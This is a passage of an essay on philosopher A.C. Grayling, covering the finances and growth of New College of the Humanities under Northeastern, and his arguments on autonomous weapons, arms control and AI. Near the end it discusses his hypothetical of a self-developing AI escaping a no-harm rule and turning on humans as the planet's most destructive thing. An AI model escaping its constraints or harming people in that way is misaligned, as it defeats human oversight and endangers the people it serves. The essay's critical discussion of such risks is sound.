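Demand was much weaker than the supporters expected. NCH had 180 places for 2012, and by April it had received 355 applications and made 91 offers. About 60 students enrolled. *Grayling's private college is a model of narrowing participation*, published in The Conversation, noted that the college had no licence to teach international students, one of the groups most likely to pay. British students could not get government loans for the fees. By spring 2015 NCH had about 160 students, against an original target of 375 and later talk of 1,000.

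Sixty students were far too few for the business plan. At full fees they would have paid about £1.1 million a year, and many had scholarships, while the investors' money implied running costs of up to £5 million a year. Even 160 students could have paid at most £2.9 million in the year when the college was supposed to break even. In Northeastern University London's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2025), the trustees blame the university's negative general reserves on losses in its "infancy and growth phases", and write that it has only recently begun to move from an operating deficit towards breaking even.

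Northeastern University, a non-profit university in Boston, announced in November 2018 that it would buy the college, and completed the purchase in February 2019. The new owner soon changed what kind of institution it was:

- In February 2020 the college gained the power to award its own taught degrees, and 131 existing students transferred to them.
- In June 2020 it became a registered charity.
- In July 2022 it became Northeastern University London, the first new university that the Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, had approved under its own powers.

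The investors did sell, as Barnett had feared, but the buyer was a non-profit that has put money into the college. As a charity, the university cannot pay profits to shareholders. It must also now keep its fees for home undergraduates within the government's cap, which was £9,535 in 2025-26. Grayling had said in The Independent's *Dons defend plan for £18,000-a-year college* that the £9,000 ceiling would be "shattered in a few years", but thirteen years after NCH opened, the cap had risen by only £535. He had a better case on costs. He cited a Cambridge study that put the cost of educating a humanities student at £17,500 a year, and English universities now commonly use overseas students' fees to cover the shortfall from home students' fees.

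### The university today

In the year to June 2025 the university had 509 students on its own London courses and 1,321 study-abroad students from Northeastern. The Higher Education Statistics Agency counted 1,060 students in 2024-25, presumably because it included apprentices, who study for a degree while working, and left out the study-abroad students.

The university's income rose from £10.2 million in the year to June 2020 to £62.6 million in 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history Northeastern University*, and the 2025 accounts give £108.1 million. But £39 million of the 2025 income was grants from Boston for buildings and equipment, and the trustees acknowledge that the university still relies on its parent's support.

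The evidence on teaching is mixed. The university received Bronze, the lowest of the three awards, in the government's Teaching Excellence Framework (TEF) in 2023. Bronze still means that students' experience and results are "typically high quality", according to the Office for Students' *TEF 2023 ratings* (2023). The ratings were meant to last four years, but the official student guide, Discover Uni's *Northeastern University London*, now shows no award. The regulator can remove a university from the results if its eligibility changes, which may explain the missing award. Ofsted, the schools and skills inspectorate, rated the apprenticeships and short skills courses "Good" in 2023.

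Students seem to like the teaching more than the administration. In the 2025 National Student Survey, the university scored below the national average on every theme when all students were counted. Undergraduates who were not apprentices rated teaching and feedback above average, but the score for organisation and management was 19 points below. The university says it scored higher for overall satisfaction than every member of the Russell Group, an association of leading research universities, from 2019 to 2021, when it was much smaller. It may have lost some of the advantages of a small college by growing rapidly.

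The university has also moved well beyond Grayling's original list of subjects. It still teaches philosophy, history, English, law and economics, but it now also teaches business, psychology, computer science and data science, and offers master's degrees in artificial intelligence, investment banking and project management. One of its three faculties covers computing, mathematics, engineering and natural sciences. The university's *Access and Participation Plan 2025-26 to 2028-29* lists about 375 undergraduates and nearly the same number of degree apprentices. Undergraduate degrees launched in 2023 offer electives and "co-op" work placements, a Northeastern speciality. Grayling had always wanted students to learn some science and workplace skills, but as additions to a humanities degree.

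The same plan shows that access is still a concern. Applicants from the least deprived fifth of areas had an offer rate of 23.2%, compared with 13.2% for those from the most deprived fifth.

### Grayling's present role

Grayling was the first Master of NCH, a post that gave him a seat on the board. According to NCH at Northeastern's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2021), he resigned as a trustee on 9 April 2021, the same day that chief executive Rob Farquharson became one.

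Grayling does not appear to run the university he founded, though author notes still give him a leading post. The Sydney Writers' Festival's *A.C. Grayling* page for 2026 calls him "Founder and Principal", and his literary agent's page calls him principal and professor of philosophy. Northeastern University London's website lists Farquharson as chief executive and Scott Wildman as "Executive Principal & Dean". Grayling is not on the board, the executive committee or the university's longer list of leaders and professional staff. The author notes may be out of date, or they may refer to an honorary position, since Wildman's title leaves room for a principal without executive duties.

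## Global agreement, technology and artificial intelligence

While still Master of NCH, Grayling wrote about the future of weapons in *The new ethics of war* (Prospect, 2017), an essay he drew from his book *War: An Enquiry*. He later treated the arms race as one example of a wider problem, in which people build dangerous things because they benefit and no country can safely stop alone. Since then he has mostly asked whether the world's countries could agree to stop together.

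### Autonomous weapons

Grayling sorts military machines by the human operator's role. With a human "in the loop", a person controls the weapon in real time, as American crews near Las Vegas did with drones over Afghanistan. With a human "on the loop", the machine selects and attacks targets itself, but a person watches and can override it. He worries most about machines with the human "out of the loop", called lethal autonomous weapons, which nobody supervises once they are programmed.

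Grayling is fairly mild about drones. He compares their operators to people who stone a victim from a safe distance, but he says the same of high-level bombing, and he thinks drones are more precise and so slightly less likely to kill bystanders. That is an important point in their favour for Grayling, who criticised the bombing of civilians in *Among the Dead Cities*.

Grayling's first objection to lethal autonomous weapons is that they may be unable to follow humanitarian law, which requires soldiers to tell military targets from everything else and to use force in proportion to the circumstances. A soldier who walks towards the machine waving his arms may be surrendering, calling for help or threatening to attack, and Grayling thinks it would be a remarkable achievement to program a machine that could tell which. He relies on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who argued that a purely logical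 being like Spock in *Star Trek* would reason badly because he lacks emotions. A machine would therefore need something like compassion to apply humanitarian principles intelligently.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Damasio's evidence is about human brains, and a machine might reach the same judgements in another way, much as a chess program finds good moves without a grandmaster's intuition. Emotions can also lead soldiers to shoot people who are surrendering. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines without fear or anger might obey the laws of war better than people do. Grayling's doubt is a good reason to demand evidence before anyone deploys such a weapon, but it doesn't show that such evidence is impossible.

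His second objection, about accountability, would apply even if the machines became very good. One of them might mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle and kill a farmer's family. The commander relied on the test results, the programmers had never heard of the village, and the manufacturer met its specification. Grayling asks which of them should answer for the deaths, or whether the government should. He thinks armies behave better when an identifiable person will be blamed. A law could make the government liable whatever the cause, as some laws do for the owners of dangerous animals, but having to pay compensation would probably restrain a government less than the threat of prison restrains a commander.

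Some automatic weapons were already in service in 2017. Grayling mentioned the US Navy's Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets and shells. Neither has to determine whether a person is surrendering. The sentry systems on the borders of Israel and South Korea were closer to what he fears. Their sensors detected people and alerted a human monitor, and he wondered how soon they would fire by themselves.

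### Can anyone contain military technology?

In 2017 Grayling argued that international agreements mostly fail to contain military technology. The Hague Conference of 1899 outlawed bombing from the air when the only aircraft were balloons and airships. In 1911 an Italian airman threw grenades at Ottoman troops in North Africa, and within about thirty years the British and Americans were bombing whole cities. Grayling accepts that the bans on chemical weapons and on the spread of nuclear weapons have partly worked. But he concludes that "belligerent technology cannot be contained", and that people would do better to try to have fewer wars.

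Grayling thinks wars come from political arrangements more than from human nature. He recommends international trade and cooperation, through bodies such as the United Nations and the European Union. He wants societies to stop treating large armies as a normal part of life, and he also wants television news to show what weapons do to people. Above all, he thinks a fairer world would have fewer conflicts.

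These may be good aims, but they don't seem easier to achieve than a weapons treaty. A government that won't give up one weapon for fear of its rivals has the same reason to keep its whole army. Trade doesn't reliably prevent war either, since Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other until 1914. Grayling still sees some place for regulation, and at the end of the essay he calls for humanitarian restraint in the wars that do happen.

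Military use of AI has since moved faster than diplomacy. In 2017 Grayling cited expert opinion that lethal autonomous weapons could be operating before the middle of the century. In *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, Mills (2026) reported that by November 2026 countries that wanted a treaty were pointing to AI-powered weapons in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. The term "AI-powered" could include weapons with a person still in the loop, so it is unclear how many of these are autonomous in Grayling's sense.

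Governments have been discussing the subject for thirteen years, more recently under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In March 2026 they were working on a draft that called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the chair of the talks already expected to miss the UN secretary-general's 2026 deadline for a binding agreement.

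The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva in November to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty. Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries worldwide in favour and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel. But the convention works by consensus. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of *The Guardian*'s report, describes an all-night session that failed to overcome Russian objections. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the parties agreed only to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be binding, and that they will keep talking until 2028.

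Grayling's pessimism looks justified so far, though the consensus rule is partly responsible. Most states in Geneva wanted to negotiate, and they could still do so outside the convention, as supporters of the landmine ban did in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and Al-Monitor notes that some European countries have recently left it because of threats from Russia.

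### Grayling's Law

Grayling named his pessimistic view in *Grayling's Law*, a 2021 essay for the website TheArticle. The law is that whatever can be done will be done if it profits those able to do it. Its corollary is that a useful thing will not be done if it would impose costs on those with the power to prevent it. His examples of the law are autonomous weapons and the genetic engineering of foetuses. His main example of the corollary is climate change, because governments know how to limit it but find doing so expensive.

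*For the Good of the World* (2022) is the book he was writing at the time. It deals with climate change, technology and injustice, and asks whether everyone could agree on how to tackle them. His argument about technology has roughly four premises:

1. Governments and companies will develop any technology that gives them an advantage, partly because they dare not fall behind their rivals.
2. Only a worldwide agreement can stop such a race, since a country that stops alone simply loses it.
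3. Countries will make the necessary sacrifices only if they share some basic values.
4. People have enough in common to find such values, despite moral relativism, the view that no moral standard holds across all cultures.

In the first premise, Grayling writes that the technologies he fears will arrive "despite every effort to prevent or outlaw them". If that is literally true, the other three premises are pointless, because an agreement is one such effort. But he also says that a solution "will require breaking Grayling's Law", so he must think of the Law as a strong tendency. This fits his acknowledgement in 2017 that the chemical and nuclear treaties had partly succeeded.

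But it may not be necessary to break the Law, which is about what people do when they expect to gain, because others can change those expectations. Moore (2022), reviewing *For the Good of the World* for *Good Reading*, finds two routes to change in the book. Countries might agree to it voluntarily, which Moore thinks unlikely, or the consequences of doing nothing might become unbearable. In the second case, countries would act out of self-interest. Inspections and sanctions can have a similar effect by making a forbidden weapon more trouble than it is worth.

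The Law also needs a clearer definition of "advantage". In 1995 the parties to the same convention that failed in Geneva banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before such weapons had come into general use, which looks like a counterexample. A defender of the Law could say that blinding lasers must have offered armies little advantage, but if the only evidence for this is that governments gave them up, the Law would be true whatever governments did.

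The third premise seems to me the most doubtful. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, when they agreed on little except that they did not want more countries to have the bomb. In Geneva, the United States, Russia and Israel all opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, despite having very different political systems and ideologies. Their opposition is easier to explain by their military interests than by a clash of values.

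Grayling could answer that these interests have a deeper source. He argues in the 2021 essay that divisions over religion, sex, rights and historical wrongs are the "hidden engine" of military and economic competition. He therefore thinks injustice is the most intractable of his three problems, though it seems the least urgent. This plausibly explains some rivalries, but countries with similar values also compete for advantage, and governments can fear each other's weapons without disagreeing about ethics.

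Grayling supports the fourth premise with an example from the *Iliad*. Achilles grieves for his friend Patroclus, and readers recognise his grief across 3,000 years and a wide cultural divide. Grayling takes this as a reason to look for common ground before accepting that conflict is inevitable. The example shows that people share emotions, but shared emotions don't guarantee shared morals. Achilles goes on to kill twelve Trojan captives at Patroclus's funeral, which few modern readers would find acceptable. A later scene supports Grayling's argument better. Achilles weeps with Priam, the father of the man he has killed in revenge, returns the body and grants an eleven-day truce for the burial, after which the war is due to resume.

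### Macwhirter's objection

Iain Macwhirter, reviewing *For the Good of the World* for *The Herald*, expected a distinguished philosopher to say what a universal ethics would look like. Instead, the book ends by calling for proportional representation, compulsory voting from sixteen and better-educated voters. Grayling writes that "genuine and effective democracy is the real key to solving the world's problems." Macwhirter finds it hard to see how an electoral system could guarantee the planet's survival. He adds that small extreme parties can hold the balance of power under proportional representation, as in Israel.

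Grayling does have a reason for ending there. If governments serve the factions that put them in office, they will avoid imposing costs on those factions, as the corollary predicts. A government that has to combine many interests might accept such costs more readily, which could help with climate policy inside a democracy.

It is much less useful against an arms race between states, some of which hold no free elections. The Geneva talks are a rough test. According to Bot Mutiny, the states that pressed hardest for binding rules were Mexico, Brazil, Panama, New Zealand, Ireland, Austria and Belgium, and all seven elect at least some of their legislators by proportional representation. But so does Israel, which opposed the treaty. The seven also have far less to lose militarily than the United States or Russia, which probably better explains their position.

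Macwhirter also complains that Grayling leaves the clash of values unresolved. Grayling broadly supports the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but acknowledges that many people now regard its rights as a Western imposition and that Islamists think it incompatible with the Qur'an. Macwhirter says Grayling then turns to democracy without really trying to answer these objections. Grayling could point out that no country voted against the Declaration and that several Muslim countries voted for it. But Saudi Arabia abstained, partly because of the right to change one's religion, and a universal ethics has to deal with such disagreements. Democracy won't settle them either, since a majority could vote to deny that right.

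In *Who Owns the Moon?*, Grayling applies the same argument to space and hopes that UN treaties can prevent conflict there. The review *Who Owns the Moon* (Kirkus Reviews, 2024) similarly complains that an appeal to people's reasonableness is a weak basis for agreement.

### His remarks on AI

Grayling's comments on AI itself are scattered and fairly brief. Ford (2017) introduces the recorded interview *AI & the Faustian Bargain with Technological Change* as the first time Grayling had publicly discussed its subjects. Ford posted it on 13 July 2017, two months after the *Prospect* essay. In the interview, Grayling calls AI and robotics an "enormous dogs leg in human history", because intelligent systems can teach themselves and become smarter.

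The interview with Jacobsen in *The Humanist* is harder to date, but it probably took place in 2024. Jacobsen mentions the recent death of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who died in April of that year, according to Philosophy Talk's *Daniel Dennett Retrospective* (2024). Grayling's book *Discriminations* had apparently not yet been published, because his answer about its publication in April 2025 has the words "that came out" in brackets. The magazine therefore probably published the interview after the book came out.

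Grayling tells Jacobsen that developers should build AI systems from the start with a rule against harming people and the environment. He sees a risk that self-developing systems will escape this rule. One of them might identify human beings as the most destructive thing on the planet and act accordingly.

In this example, Grayling confuses an instruction not to do harm with an instruction to prevent it. Only the second might give a system a reason to attack people it considers destructive, and the system would not need to escape its constraints to do so, because it would be following its instructions too literally. His story is therefore a warning about choosing the wrong goal. He comes closer to a solution when he says he would like AI to absorb the humanist principles of rationality and kindness, though he does not explain how anyone could teach them to a machine or check that it had learned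 them.

Grayling's own Law also creates a difficulty for the proposal. A weapon reliably prevented from harming people would be useless, so armies will want systems without that safeguard. If he is right about self-interest, military systems, where the safeguard matters most, will lack it unless governments agree to require it.

Grayling insists that people remain responsible whatever their machines do. This is compatible with his worry in 2017 that nobody would be accountable for an autonomous weapon. In the tractor case, the people who built and used the weapon still have moral obligations to the farmer's family. But a court has to decide which of them to punish, and a general statement that humans are responsible doesn't help it decide.

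In *Philosophy Has Been* (2024), Grayling and Ball, his colleague at Northeastern University London, argue that getting AI to act on human values is a social problem as well as a technical one. They want philosophers, lawyers, policymakers and ordinary users to help solve it. They start from OpenAI's promise to give a new team 20% of its computing resources for work on this problem in superintelligent systems. OpenAI had dissolved the team in May 2024, about three months before the article appeared, which lends some support to Grayling's Law.

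The two philosophers also point out how much AI owes to philosophy. In 1956 the Logic Theorist, one of the first AI programs, proved theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. They also see a close parallel between Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use and the language models behind chatbots, which learn statistical patterns in how people use words. The parallel is only partial, because Wittgenstein was thinking of use in practical activities, such as a builder calling "slab" and an assistant bringing one, while a model trained only on text learns which words go with "slab" without taking part in the activity. The two philosophers leave open whether such a model could truly understand language.

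Grayling is cautious about machine consciousness too. He tells Jacobsen that nobody knows what consciousness is, how it arises or how far it extends among animals, so it is hard to say what would count as recognising it in an AI system. He had met a similar problem in his work on scepticism, where he argued that people rely on background assumptions to justify particular beliefs. We assume that other people are conscious partly because they are built as we are. An AI system that talks as we do is still built differently, so that assumption helps us much less in judging whether it is conscious.

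Grayling's most practical worry is that machines might do too much of students' work for them. He thinks this would be a serious loss, because students benefit mainly from finding things out, drawing inferences and justifying their choices themselves. The one-to-one tutorials he introduced at NCH are a partial safeguard, because a tutor can ask a student to defend an essay aloud. He also expects AI to expand creative possibilities, some of which nobody can yet imagine.

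Grayling's latest book, *The Challenge of the Future*, came out in May 2026. On the London Review Bookshop's page for the book, the publisher says it is about a time of rapid change "from AI to transhumanism" (using technology to take people beyond their present physical and mental limits). The publisher says that calling a halt cannot be the whole answer, and that Grayling asks what people want to keep from the past to help them decide what they want from the future.
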